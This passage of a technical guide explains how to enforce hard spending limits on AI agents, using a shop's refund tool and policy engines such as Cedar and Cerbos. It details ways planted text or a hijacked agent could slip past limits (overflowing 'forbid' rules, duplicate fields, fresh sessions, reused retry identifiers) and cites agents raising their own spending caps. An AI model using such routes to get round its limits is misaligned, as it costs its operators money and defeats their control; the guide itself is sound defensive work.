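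Some costs, such as the price of a model call, are unknown until the call finishes. For these, Khan's system accepts the final charge that the model provider reports, without verifying it. This is still much safer than relying on the agent, because an attacker who plants text in an email doesn't control the provider's bill.

### Checking one value and running another

A correct check does not help if the tool receives a different value from the one checked. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) describes a flaw in json5, a library for reading structured text, that let a user hide an `isAdmin` setting inside another field. An application that searched the user's data for forbidden field names could miss the hidden setting and pass it to the policy engine.

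A refund call could exploit a similar mismatch by including `amount_each` twice, once as 20 and once as 90. Some JSON readers keep the first value and others keep the last. If the enforcement point and the tool use different readers, the shop could count only $20 toward the limit for every $90 it refunds.

The enforcement point should read the call once, reject it if a field appears twice, and build a new request from the values it has checked, so that the tool never receives the model's original text. Cedar's security guidance also calls for applications to normalize their input before they request a decision.

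### Errors that switch off a rule

A bad value can also make a calculation fail outright. The outcome then depends on how the policy engine handles a rule it could not evaluate.

Cedar policies consist of `permit` and `forbid` rules. Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` applies and no `forbid` does, and it refuses everything else. If evaluating a rule causes an error, Cedar ignores that rule. This can only lead to more refusals when the rule is a `permit`, but ignoring a `forbid` can let through the request it was meant to stop. Cedar's operator reference warns about this in its notes on arithmetic, where an overflow counts as an error.

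Suppose the shop writes its dollar limit like this, leaving out the running total for the moment:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund_orders", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund_orders", resource)
when { context.order_count * context.amount_cents > 500000 };
```

The `context` is the data that the enforcement point sends along with the request, and 500,000 cents is $5,000. Three requests give these results:

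| Orders | Cents per order | Product | The `forbid` rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2,000 | 360,000 | Does not apply | Allow |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | Applies | Refuse |
| 8,000 | 2,000,000,000,000,000 | Overflow error | Ignored | Allow |

Cedar denies the $160,000 request but allows the one for $20 trillion per order. No payment company would pay that, but some refund tools reduce an excessive amount to whatever the customer paid. Such a tool would refund all 8,000 orders in full, for a total of $480,000 at an average of $60 each. A separate `forbid` for amounts above 10,000 cents would stop the request, because comparing two numbers cannot overflow, while multiplying them can.

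A missing field can have the same effect. One Cloud Please describes a policy that lets users connect to any endpoint, with a `forbid` that blocks the administrators' endpoint unless `viaAdminNetwork` is true. For connections from outside the admin network, the application left the field out instead of setting it to false. The `forbid` then caused an error, so Cedar ignored the `forbid` and anyone could connect to the administrators' endpoint.

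Before anyone uses a rule, Cedar's validator compares it with a description of the expected data. The validator would catch the missing field, because it requires a rule to test whether an optional field is present before reading it. Cedar's security page says validated rules cause no runtime errors when requests and data match the description, but the more detailed validation guide lists integer overflow among the exceptions, so the validator would not catch the overflow. The shop's `forbid` rule could therefore pass validation and still fail on the largest requests.

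### Putting the limit inside the permit

A safer version bounds each factor first and makes the whole limit a condition of the `permit`:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund_orders", resource)
when {
  context.order_count >= 1 && context.order_count <= 200 &&
  context.amount_cents >= 1 && context.amount_cents <= 10000 &&
  context.used_cents + context.order_count * context.amount_cents <= 500000
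};
```

Here `used_cents` is S + R from the counter store. Cedar evaluates conditions joined by `&&` from left to right and stops at the first false one. A request for 8,000 orders fails at `order_count <= 200`, so Cedar never reaches the multiplication. When it does multiply, both factors are small enough that the result cannot overflow.

The shop could put the same bounds in a `forbid` rule, joined by "or", which would also handle huge numbers. The `permit` is safer because it also covers errors nobody anticipated. If the counter store is down and `used_cents` is missing, the `permit` causes an error and Cedar ignores it. With no other `permit`, Cedar then refuses the request, so the check fails closed. If the missing field caused an error in a `forbid`, Cedar would ignore that rule too, which would remove the limit.

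Cedar needs only one applicable `permit`, so under this arrangement a general one added for testing would let every refund through. The shop has to make sure that no other `permit` covers `refund_orders`. As a second barrier, it can add `forbid` rules that each make a single comparison, such as one that blocks amounts above 10,000 cents.

AWS's transfer samples include both designs. The 3,000 limit is a `forbid` that AWS tells users to pair with a `permit` for transfers, while the 60,000 limit is a condition of the `permit` itself. These rules are written in Dogwood, which AWS describes as following Cedar's authorization model, but AWS does not state in its documentation of temporal policies what happens when a sum overflows.

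This could matter if Dogwood also ignores a rule that overflows and if refused requests count toward the sum. AWS's documents conflict on the second point. An attacker could then have the agent request a transfer of 9,223,372,036,854,775,807. The `forbid` would refuse it, but the amount would stay in the sum for five minutes, and any further transfer in that time would cause an overflow and get past the limit. A builder can check this with two calls in a test account. With the limit in the `permit`, the same trick would block transfers until the huge amount left the window, but it would lose no money.

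### Denying when a rule fails

Cerbos, another policy engine, used to treat errors much as Cedar does. If a condition could not be evaluated, typically because of an unknown field or a wrong type, Cerbos logged the error and treated the condition as unmet. Olivier (2026), in *Cerbos PDP v0.55.0*, explains that this is safe for a rule that allows something, but that a broken deny rule "quietly widens access". The release, from August 2026, adds a strict mode that denies the affected action instead.

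Strict mode is off by default, so upgrading alone changes nothing. When it is on, an error in a shared variable denies only the actions whose conditions use that variable, so a mistake in a rule about sending email need not stop refunds. Operators can run their existing policy tests under strict mode before they switch it on for live traffic. They should switch it on for a spending limit, and the tests should include a missing amount and a multiplication whose result is too large to store.

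A Cedar user can get a similar result in the enforcement point. Cedar returns any evaluation errors along with its decision, and One Cloud Please suggests that an application could override an "allow" whenever there are errors. This is cruder than Cerbos's version because an error in any rule evaluated for the request blocks the request, even if that rule is unrelated to the limit. That seems acceptable for refunds, since staff can still issue urgent ones by hand.

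Neither safeguard replaces the bounds on the values. A negative amount, a multiplication result that has overflowed and wrapped around, and a price in the wrong unit are all ordinary numbers, so a policy engine can compare them with the limit without raising an error.

### Constraints for the refund tool

| Parameter | Required constraint | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| `amount_each` | A whole number of cents from 1 to 10,000, and no more than the customer paid | Enforcement point, before any multiplication, using the order records |
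| Unit and currency | One conversion to cents in the limit's currency, with the original currency taken from the order record | Trusted code, before the check |
| `filter` | A saved list of 1 to 200 distinct orders | Trusted code, before the check; the tool pays only the orders on the list |
| Number of orders | The length of the saved list, never a number from the call | Enforcement point |
| Charge for the call | Number of orders times cents per order, calculated after both have passed their bounds | Enforcement point |
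| Running total | S + R from the counter store; with the new charge, at most 500,000 cents | Condition of the only `permit` that covers the tool |
| Missing, repeated or unreadable fields | Refuse the call | Enforcement point, when it reads the call and again if the policy engine reports an error |

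## Deciding whose counter is charged

The enforcement point adds each charge to a running total kept for one identity, such as a user, team or session. That identity is the counter key. The shop's $5,000 limit applies per team, so its key is the team. If the caller can choose which total a charge is added to, the limit enforces nothing, even when the charge and the total are correct. An attacker who can influence the field that sets the key can start a new total at zero with each new value.

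### Sessions as counter keys

AWS's history-based rules count only within one session, so a caller can get around a limit by opening more sessions. The application that calls the gateway, which is AWS's enforcement point, creates the session ID and sends it with each request. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* gives the example of a limit of three transfers per session. A caller who opens 40 sessions could make 120 transfers under that limit, or move $200,000 under a limit of $5,000 per session.

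AWS describes such a limit as "not a security control against a determined caller". That description also fits the $60,000 trading cap in AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), which lasts only until a new session begins.

The application sends the session ID in a request header, separately from the parameters the model writes, so text planted in an email can't normally change it. But the attacker may not need to change it, because AWS recommends a new session for each conversation. A support agent might well treat each incoming email as a new conversation, in which case 40 emails would open 40 sessions.

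For daily budgets, AWS suggests a stable ID for each user instead. This doesn't quite fit the shop's team limit, because the gateway combines the session ID with the caller's authenticated identity, so two employees who send the same ID still get separate totals. That stops one user from using up another's allowance, but a team of ten employees with their own logins could refund $50,000 a day. The shop could have the agent log in as the team, but AWS advises keeping sessions as narrow as possible. It also allows only one authorization request at a time per session, so a team-wide session would be slow for the teams that issue the most refunds.

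AWS's documents also conflict on requests without a session ID. According to the manual, the gateway rejects them if any history-based rule exists, but according to AWS's article, the service generates an ID, so the request starts with an empty history. If the article is right, a caller could reset the count on every request by omitting the session ID header. A builder can check which account is right by setting a limit of one call and sending the same request twice without the header.

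### Taking the key from an authenticated identity

Deriving the counter's key from something the caller can't make up fixes this. The shop's enforcement point should read the user from the signed login token, look up that user's team in the shop's own records and count the action against that team's limit. The session ID then doesn't affect the team's total, however many conversations the user opens.

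This works only if identities are hard to create. An agent that can register users or issue access keys can start a new total as easily as it could by changing a session ID. Similarly, under a limit of $100 per customer, an attacker with 50 accounts could still collect $5,000.

A limit at a higher level caps what an attacker can gain from extra identities. If the shop has six teams, their limits add up to $30,000 a day. The shop could add a limit of $12,000 for the whole account, charge each refund to both the team's counter and the account's, and refuse any refund that would exceed either limit. But with only broad limits, one hijacked conversation can use up the team's $5,000 and leave honest customers waiting until the next day. Adding a session limit of, say, $300 per conversation underneath the team limit would prevent this.

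AWS sells a separate control that can count requests by cloud identity or by a field in the login token, as *Add rate limits to a gateway* explains. AWS's list of permitted keys also includes the tool and the model but not the session ID, so opening new sessions doesn't reset the caller's count. However, this control can't express the shop's limit, because *Rate limit metrics* lists only requests, tokens and connections, measured per second or per minute. Even one request a minute allows 1,440 a day, and each could refund many orders.

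These limits also fail open by default, meaning AWS lets a request through if the rate-limit service is down or the gateway can't determine the key. A request whose login token has no team field could therefore bypass a limit grouped by team. AWS advises against relying on these limits alone for security, so the shop needs its own counter for refunds.

### Carrying the identity through a chain of services

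An employee's request may reach the gateway twice, first on its way to the agent and again when the agent calls the refund tool. The second time, the immediate sender is the agent, so a gateway that checked only the sender could not identify the employee responsible.

AWS handles this with a signed token, called a workload access token:

1. The first gateway creates a token containing the session ID and the original caller's identity.
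2. Runtime, the AWS service that hosts the agent, receives the token. When the agent calls a tool, Runtime exchanges it for a new one with the same two values.
3. The gateway in front of the tool reads those values and checks the call against the history of the original session.

The agent's code doesn't handle the token and can't forge one, so a hijacked agent can't move its calls into a fresh session partway through the chain. The token expires after 15 minutes. It doesn't stop a caller from starting a new session at the beginning of the chain, because the first gateway signs whatever session ID the caller sent.

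The chain breaks when a request passes between gateways and agents in different AWS accounts or Regions, because AWS states that its history-based rules don't control those requests. It also breaks at any component that doesn't forward the token, such as another vendor's gateway or a company's own server cluster, unless the company adds code to pass it on. The gateway also needs permission to obtain tokens. Without it, AWS says, "enforcement fails", and a builder should test whether this means requests stop or go through unchecked.

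### Timestamps

The time on a call determines whether it falls inside the 24-hour window, so it matters as much as the key. Suppose `refund_orders` accepted a `requested_at` field and the enforcement point used it to date the charge. A call dated two days ago would never count toward today's total. A call dated next week would pass too, because the enforcement point would add up the charges from the 24 hours before that date and find none.

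The enforcement point should therefore timestamp every charge using a clock that neither the model nor the caller can set. InfoQ reports that using the Dogwood project's language requires trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, and strict separation between customers' histories.

### Retry identifiers

If the reply to a refund request gets lost, the agent can't tell whether the refund went through. Many payment systems let the caller attach an identifier, often called an idempotency key, and reuse it when retrying. If the system has already processed a request with that key, it returns the earlier result instead of paying twice. An enforcement point that also recognises the key can avoid charging the counter twice for the same refund.

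This becomes dangerous when the enforcement point skips the second charge but the tool still carries out a second refund. Suppose the agent refunds 180 orders at $20 each under the identifier `retry-1`, and planted text then leads it to reuse that identifier for 180 different orders. The enforcement point treats the second call as a retry and adds nothing to the counter. The tool ignores the identifier and pays out another $3,600. After 40 calls under that identifier, the shop has paid out $144,000, but the counter has recorded only $3,600.

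Zhu and Wang argue in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) that an identifier must be tied to one allowance, one receiver, one exact effect and one maximum charge. For the shop, the enforcement point should create the identifier when it saves the list of orders, and refuse any later call that uses it with a different list or amount. It should also send the same identifier to the payment company. If the company doesn't support identifiers, each attempt might make another payment, so the enforcement point has to charge every attempt against the allowance.

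If the model chooses the identifier, it may also make the opposite mistake and invent a new one when it retries, which makes the retry look like a new refund. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) recommends that the program around the model assign one identifier to each intended action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) instead computes the identifier from the agent's name, the action, its parameters and a block of time. The model then doesn't choose the identifier, but a retry can fall in a later block than the original request. With one-hour blocks, a refund sent at 10:59 and retried at 11:01 gets two identifiers, and the customer may get two refunds. An identifier stored with the saved order list avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the time.

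The enforcement point has to record the charge and the identifier together. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system that saved them in separate database transactions. If the database stored the record but crashed before confirming it, the system reported an error and released the identifier, so a retry would create a second record of the same call. This conclusion comes from reading the code. The crash happened once in testing, but no run produced the duplicate. For a spending limit, a duplicate charge only wastes some of the allowance. Storing the identifier first and losing the charge would be much worse, because the retry would run without being counted.

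### Sub-agents

Some agents start sub-agents to work on parts of a job. If the counter key is the agent's name, each sub-agent begins with a full allowance. Ten sub-agents with $5,000 each could refund $50,000. Fernandez's protocol, described earlier, counts this way, and N agents working on the same resource got two approvals each, exactly 2N in total.

Requiring each sub-agent's limit to be no higher than its parent's doesn't cap what the sub-agents can do in total. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes such a rule, with trusted infrastructure signing and keeping the record of delegation from the human to the last sub-agent. Keeping that record away from the agent is sensible, but ten sub-agents with limits of $4,000 each would satisfy the rule and could still refund $40,000 between them.

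The sub-agents' allowances have to come out of the parent's. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) states the condition for every agent A:

c_A + (sum of the budgets of A's sub-agents) ≤ B_A

Here c_A is what agent A spends directly and B_A is its budget. The inequality requires A's direct spending plus its sub-agents' budgets to be at most B_A. For example, a coordinator with $5,000 could keep $500 and give three sub-agents $1,500 each. If every agent meets this condition, the whole tree spends no more than the top agent's budget. An agent without sub-agents spends at most its own budget. If each sub-agent's branch stays within its budget, then A's branch stays within B_A, and the same reasoning applies at each level up to the top. Retries draw on the same budgets, so they don't raise this limit.

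*L3M* (2026) treats these allowances as loans. The program that runs the agents refuses a loan larger than what the parent has left, and returns the loan to the parent's account when the sub-agent retires. However, reclaiming an allowance too early can let agents exceed the limit. Zhu and Wang describe two workers that share a budget of two payments, one each. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator assumes A failed and gives A's share to B. B pays again, and then A's original payment completes, which makes three payments on a budget of two. As with any payment whose outcome is unclear, the coordinator should have kept A's share reserved until the payment system ruled out a late completion.

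The alternative to splitting is to charge the whole family of agents to one counter. *FactGate* (2026) does this for a gateway that limits how much data agents can read, but each top-level task has its own counter, so two separately approved tasks on the same data together get twice the limit. The shop avoids this by charging the team's counter, whatever task the agents are working on.

| Arrangement for ten sub-agents | Most they can refund | Main drawback |
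|---|---|---|
| $5,000 each | $50,000 | The limit grows with every new sub-agent |
| $500 each, taken from one $5,000 allowance | $5,000 | One can run out while the others have money left |
| One shared $5,000 counter | $5,000 | Every call has to reach the counter, and one sub-agent can use it all |

Zhu and Wang prove that sub-agents need separate shares of the limit if they must keep working while cut off from each other, because neither can tell whether the other has already spent the last dollar. The shop's sub-agents all go through one enforcement point, so a shared team counter suits the shop better, perhaps with a smaller cap on each sub-agent.

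### When the agent keeps its own count

So far the shop has trusted whoever keeps the total. But two agents from different companies may have no counter they both trust, and the agent keeping the count may itself be corrupt. *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a limit on the number of messages an agent may send.

Their method uses a hash function, H, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to run backwards. Suppose a user allows an agent three messages to a partner agent:

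1. The agent picks a secret starting value s₀ and computes s₁ from s₀, s₂ from s₁ and s₃ from s₂. Each step is sⱼ = H(sⱼ₋₁, j, session ID, partner's name).
2. The user's software signs the end value s₃ together with the length, 3.
3. With its first message, the agent sends s₃, the signature and s₂. The partner checks the signature, checks that hashing s₂ gives s₃, and lowers its count of remaining messages from 3 to 2.
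4. The second message carries s₁, and the partner checks that it hashes to s₂.
5. The third carries s₀, which must hash to s₁. The count is now zero.

To send a fourth message, the agent would need a value that comes before s₀ in the chain, and it has none. It could build a new chain, but the partner would reject it without the user's signature. Because every step includes the session ID and the partner's name, the agent can't reuse the chain in another session or with another partner.

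An honest partner could also enforce the limit by counting up to the signed number. Beyond enforcing the limit, the links let the partner trace each message to the agent that sent it and to that agent's owner. In tests by Avizheh and colleagues, handling a message took only 0.03 milliseconds on each side.

The agent can't send unlimited messages by starting new sessions either, because a trusted provider counts the sessions between each pair of agents. If the user allows ten sessions of three messages, the agent can send at most 30.

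When an agent deals with several partners, none of them can see which links it has used with the others, so the user divides the total into separate chains. A budget of 200 messages could become ten chains of 20, each tied to one partner. The user's software combines the ten end values into a single value by repeated hashing, in a structure called a Merkle tree, and signs that value and the chain length. Each partner gets a short proof that its chain belongs to the signed set. Because the split is fixed, messages left over on one partner's chain can't be used with another partner.

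If the agent doesn't know its partners in advance, the user gives it a set of one-time signing keys, and the agent approves each new chain with one of them. Avizheh and colleagues assume that no key is used twice. But a corrupt coordinating agent that controls the keys could use the same key to approve chains for two partners, and neither partner would see the other's chain.

Avizheh and colleagues' guarantee requires at least one honest agent in each session, because two corrupt agents can keep sending and accepting messages after the sender's last link. The method counts messages, so a single message could ask for a $5,000 refund. A variant could make each link worth one dollar, so that a $20 refund would use up 20 links. The shop doesn't need this while it trusts its own counter store, but it might if another company's agent could request refunds from it.

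## Refusing an action before it runs

Once the enforcement point has determined how much a call could cost and whose counter to charge, it has to allow or refuse the call before any money moves. A check that runs after the payment can record an overrun but can't recover the money.

### From request to settlement

The shop's enforcement point handles each `refund_orders` call in seven steps. The figures come from the earlier example of 180 orders at $20 each, in which staff refund five of the orders by hand before the tool reaches them.

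1. Parse the request once, reject repeated or unreadable fields, and convert the amount to whole cents.
2. Run the filter and save the list of matching orders.
3. Calculate r, the most the call could pay out: 180 × $20 = $3,600.
4. Reserve r. In one indivisible step, compare S + R + r with the limit on every counter that applies, and add r to R only if all of them have room.
5. Execute the call by giving the tool the saved list and its identifier.
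6. Settle by replacing the $3,600 reservation with the final charge of $3,500.
7. Release the unused $100.

The last two steps take a single write to the counter store, because subtracting $3,600 from R and adding $3,500 to S frees the $100.

*Pollard* (2026), which describes a control layer for agents, applies the test in step 4 to every scope a call falls under and creates the reservation in the same database transaction. The shop's scopes are the team's dollars, the team's orders and any limit for the whole account. If a call would exceed any of these limits, all the counters must stay unchanged, or refused calls would gradually use up the other limits.

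The amount in step 3 has to come from records the agent can't alter. The payment service in *TrustBound* (2026) reads the amount only from the authenticated checkout, so it rejects a signed $200 checkout that arrives with separate data giving the price as $1.

Some systems only perform what *Agent libOS* calls a preflight check, which rejects an operation that would exceed the limit but reserves nothing for one that passes. This gives the agent a quick answer, but two calls can both pass before either is added to the total, and together they can exceed the limit. The enforcement point therefore still has to reserve the amount each call will use.

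For some actions, nobody can calculate the maximum loss with certainty. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) follows a similar sequence for these, but reserves enough to cover the loss at a chosen level of statistical confidence. It doesn't immediately return the unused part to the budget. The shop knows its refund amounts in advance, so it can calculate the maximum with certainty and return what it doesn't use.

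### When the program crashes partway

After a crash, the recorded total must never be too low, because the agent could then exceed the limit. It may be too high, although some customers will then wait for a refund.

| Crash point | Paid | Recorded | On restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reservation | $0 | $0 | Nothing to repair; the agent can send the call again |
| After the reservation, before any payment request leaves | $0 | $3,600 | Release the reservation, but only with proof that no request left |
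| During the payments | $0 to $3,500 | $3,600 | Ask the payment company about each order by its identifier, then finish or settle |
| After the payments, before settlement | $3,500 | $3,600 | Look up the results and settle; if they are unclear, settle at $3,600 |
| During settlement | $3,500 | $3,600 or $3,500 | Check which total the store holds and settle if it hasn't done so |

This works because the reservation comes before the payment. If the tool paid first, a crash could leave $3,500 paid but unrecorded. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes the same order for a payment ledger, where a trusted routine writes the entry before asking the payment provider to act. Retries reuse the entry's identifier, and the routine never removes or lowers an entry. That last rule is stricter than the shop's and would prevent the shop from getting back the $100 in step 7.

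The last row of the table assumes that settlement is one transaction. If the counter store can't make both changes in one transaction, the enforcement point should add the $3,500 before it removes the $3,600. A crash between the two steps would then leave a recorded total of $7,100 and block refunds until someone repaired the record. In the opposite order, a crash would leave a recorded total of $0 despite $3,500 in real payments.

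Reservations kept after a crash pile up. A single abandoned reservation of $3,600 leaves the team with $1,400. *Pollard* therefore makes each reservation a lease, which expires if the worker that made it disappears. But suppose a worker reserves $3,600, stalls until its lease expires, and then pays. If another worker has reserved and paid the same amount in the meantime, the shop has paid out $7,200. *Pollard* acknowledges that its exact guarantee covers only calls whose workers hold the lease until settlement.

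Payments need a stricter rule. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, releases a reservation only if signing did not complete, because once a signed payment has left the signing program, the agent could submit it at any time. *TrustBound* likewise keeps a claimed allowance reserved even after someone retires it, so $300 claimed from a $500 travel budget stays unavailable. When a lease expires, the shop should query the payment company and free the money only on the basis of its answer.

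If the enforcement point can't reach the counter store at all, it should fail closed and leave urgent refunds to staff.

### Closing the other routes

Complete mediation means that every route to an operation passes through the check. The shop doesn't have it if the agent can open the payment company's website in a browser, read the payment key from a configuration file, or ask a second agent that has its own refund tool.

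The simplest way to close these routes is to keep the payment credentials where the agent can't access them. The refund tool holds them and accepts requests only from the enforcement point. A builder can test this by logging in to the agent's machine and trying to issue a one-cent refund while bypassing the enforcement point. Every attempt should fail for lack of credentials. An attempt that fails only because the agent lacks the address to send the request to doesn't show that the system is protected, since an email could supply the address.

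*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) explains that the check can't sit in the agent's own program, often called the orchestration layer, which combines the model with its prompts, memory and control flow. That program processes untrusted text, so the defender has to assume that an attacker may control what it does. Errico adds that companies often give agents far broader credentials than their work requires, which makes any gap in the check more harmful.

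The agent also must not be able to change the limit, the counter or the policy. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten leading models tested by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale got around their users' rules and raised a spending cap. The shop should therefore keep the policy file out of any repository the agent can edit. It should also give the agent no tool that resets a counter, though letting the agent read the running total is harmless. Staff should raise limits from an account and a device the agent can't use, and any confirmation message should go somewhere the agent can't read.

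### Requests larger than the remaining allowance

Suppose a team has refunded 20 orders at $20 each today, which leaves 180 orders and $4,600 under its limits. The agent then asks to refund 230 orders at $20 each. The total of $4,600 is within the dollar limit, but the request exceeds the order limit by 50. The enforcement point can refuse the whole request or refund 180 of the orders.

Refunding 180 customers looks more helpful, but it requires a way to choose them. If the tool takes the first 180 rows the database returns, the choice is arbitrary and may change between runs. If the model chooses, text in a customer's email can influence who gets paid. Trusted code could apply a predictable rule that staff can explain to the other 50 customers, such as oldest claim first. But that rule needs the complete list, and the lookup described earlier stops at the 201st order.

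Partial execution also guarantees an attacker a payout. In the kettle email, the attacker asked for $95 on each of 4,000 orders. The shop pays nothing if the enforcement point refuses the whole call, but it pays 52 refunds, or $4,940, if the enforcement point trims the call to fit a full day's allowance.

Some actions make no sense if only partly completed. Half of a database migration may be worse than none, and an email that corrects a mistake should reach everyone who received the mistake. Refunds are independent of each other, so a tool could issue only some of them. But a later request with the same filter could match the 180 orders already refunded, so the tool has to exclude them.

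The shop should refuse the whole request by default. If it wants partial refunds, it can offer them as a separate operation in which trusted code picks the orders and a member of staff sees the list. After a refusal, the model can still send a smaller request of its own, and an attacker can steer that request too, but the limit still caps the loss.

Trimming is more reasonable for text generation. *Concordat* caps the model's next response at the number of tokens left in the budget. This may cut the answer short, but it doesn't require choosing between customers. *Insuring Every Action* handles a request that would exceed the limit by running a safe default action fixed in advance or passing the decision to a person.

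### What a refusal should tell the agent

An agent that can't distinguish a refusal from a technical fault will probably try again. Retry loops were the largest group in Khan's catalogue of overruns, so the reply has to make clear that repeating the call won't help. For the 230 orders, the enforcement point could return:

```
status: refused
orders_refunded: 0
limit: 200 orders per team per 24 hours
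remaining: 180
retry_same_request: never
next_step: pass to staff
```

The reply gives "never" as the retry time because 230 orders exceed the limit even on a day with no other refunds. A request for 190 orders would fit once ten of the earlier refunds left the window, so the reply could give that time instead. A payment with an unknown outcome needs a different status from a refusal, because an agent that mistakes it for one might promise the customer a new refund.

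Including the remaining allowance in a refusal gives an attacker little, because an agent under the attacker's influence could find the figure anyway by trying different sizes. Halving the range each time would take at most eight attempts for a number up to 200. The refusal shouldn't repeat text from the request, because the model reads the reply as new input. After a few refusals in one conversation, the enforcement point should stop accepting refund calls from that conversation and alert staff. *Pollard* logs the kind of operation it blocked and a digest of the request, a short fingerprint that identifies the contents without storing them.

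Telling the agent its budget in advance may also reduce refusals. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) had one agent write code and another review it on 70 programming problems. Agents with a budget had 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, and saw updates on how much they had used. Agents without one had no token limit, up to six rounds and no updates. The agents with a budget used an average of 3,461 tokens, compared with 34,606 for those without. They solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

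The experiment can't separate the effect of the updates from that of the lower limit on rounds. The 50,000-token ceiling probably explains little of the typical saving, since the average run with a budget used only 7% of that ceiling. Ye and Tan treat such updates as soft enforcement because an agent may ignore them, and use a separate monitor to stop the run.

### Costs known only after the call

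The enforcement point can't know the price of a model call in advance, but it can calculate a maximum if the provider lets it cap the length of the answer. Khan's budget library reserves

r = estimated input tokens × input price + output cap × output price

and refuses the call before sending it if r exceeds what is left. For example, an estimated 10,000 input tokens at $1 per million and a cap of 2,000 output tokens at $5 per million give a reservation of $0.02. If the input turns out to be 5,000 tokens and the answer 400, the call costs $0.007 and the library returns $0.013.

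Khan's guarantee that the total cost stays within the budget rests on five assumptions:

- The estimate is never below the number of input tokens the provider bills.
- The budget is small enough for the arithmetic not to overflow.
- The provider never bills more output tokens than the cap.
- The charge it reports is at least the amount it really bills.
- Its prices don't change during the session.

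Someone who can put text into the prompt can attack the first assumption. Khan's default estimator bases its estimate on the request's length in bytes and, for Anthropic's models, doubles the result. Without the doubling, the worst underestimate was a factor of 1.88, for requests with nested tool descriptions. The doubling narrowly covered that case, but Khan warns that crafted input could make an estimator's error exceed its margin.

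The fourth assumption has failed in practice. Khan cites four reports of missing or wrong usage figures and simulates the consequences using 1,000 pairs of reservations and costs from real calls. With accurate figures, none of 1,000 sessions exceeded the budget. When the simulated provider reported half the true cost, 666 sessions exceeded it, and the average overrun was 13.9%. When the provider reported a fifth of the true cost, every session went over, by an average of 137.9%. Comparing the total with the real bill after every three calls reduced that average overrun to about 23%. Keeping the full reservation as the final charge, as described earlier, makes the fourth assumption unnecessary.

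#### Tighter estimates

A cautious estimate ties up money that the agent won't spend. Khan puts the default estimator's reservations at four to six times the actual cost, and compares it with two alternatives:

| Estimator | Reserved, as a multiple of actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Length in bytes, with a fixed margin | Mean 6.20, median 2.51 | Negligible |
| Adaptive version of the same estimator | Median 2.11 | Negligible |
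| Direct count with the tokenizer | About 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

A minority of calls with very large reservations pull the first estimator's mean above its median. Because the library returns the excess after each call, over-reserving mainly matters while calls are running and when the budget is nearly used up.

In one of Khan's trials, an agent had 40 tasks to do on a budget of $0.05. It completed 22 for $0.0404, and the library refused the other 18 although $0.0096 was left. The average completed task had cost about $0.0018, but reservations in that run were 5.64 times the actual cost, so the next task needed a reservation of about $0.0104. If reservations had matched actual costs, the remaining money would have paid for about five more tasks.

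#### Hidden reasoning

Some models write long reasoning that providers bill for but users never see. Khan reports that this hidden text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer and that the output cap doesn't limit it. This breaks the third assumption, so the guarantee excludes OpenAI's o-series, Anthropic's models with extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1.

Providers offer separate controls for reasoning tokens, such as Anthropic's `thinking.budget_tokens`, and the reservation can include their cost. A budget of 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million adds $0.01536. Khan's paper gives the reservation as 15,360 units of $0.00001, or $0.1536, which is ten times as much and looks like a unit error. Reserving too much doesn't breach the limit, but the same error in the other direction would let the agent exceed it.

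Output caps may also differ in whether they count reasoning tokens. A builder can test this by setting a low cap, asking a hard question, and comparing the billed output tokens with the cap.

### Limits that act one call late

Many budget tools add up costs only after each call returns, so they can stop the next call but not the one that crosses the limit. Khan tested five common set-ups and Khan's own budget library on a task that made an agent retry repeatedly, with a budget of $0.02. Each of the five set-ups exceeded the budget in all 30 of its runs, while the library never did. These runs used a setting that makes a model's output nearly deterministic, so each set of 30 counts as little more than one observation. A separate test with varied outputs is more persuasive, because the library kept within its budget in all 160 runs.

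Three of the five set-ups limited steps or turns instead of dollars, so their failure shows only that a call count is a poor substitute for a spending limit. The other two counted dollars, but too late to prevent overspending. A builder can do better without Khan's library, since a four-line Python counter that reserved the same estimate before each call also stayed within budget when a single agent was running.

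Ye and Tan say their monitor acts late because token use is unknown until a call returns, so a contract can't stop one large call from exceeding the budget. In one of their trials, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000, 40% over, before the monitor halted it. They present this as evidence that enforcement works, but although the monitor ended the run, it failed to enforce a hard limit.

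Khan later tested Ye and Tan's software and found that it could refuse a call in advance. In the first test, the software's built-in wrapper crashed every time, so Khan enforced the limit by other means, and that result is weak evidence about the software. A later test with a corrected set-up had no overruns. Refusing a call in advance therefore depends on whether the operator reserves a maximum before the call, since the same software can run with or without that reservation.

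A builder who has only a late monitor can still enforce a hard limit if every call has a known maximum cost, m. The monitor should stop the agent once spending exceeds B − m. Each call then starts with at most B − m spent and ends with at most B spent. This assumes that calls run one at a time. For the shop's original refund tool, m could be $380,000, so a late monitor would not help at any threshold.

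### An attack on the agent's bill

An attacker can cost a company money without access to a payment tool. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies denial-of-wallet attacks, which run up the bill for the model itself. The attacker controls the answers from an outside service that the agent already uses, such as a document search, but has no access to the victim's computer or account.

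The service returns a plausible page padded with useless text, plus a hint that more results are on the next page. The agent's program usually keeps each answer in the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model at every step. The company therefore pays for the first page's padding again on every later call. If the first prompt has P tokens and each answer adds T, the input over N calls is

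N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2

With P and T both at 1,000, ten calls process 55,000 input tokens and twenty process 210,000, so doubling the number of calls almost quadruples the cost of input tokens.

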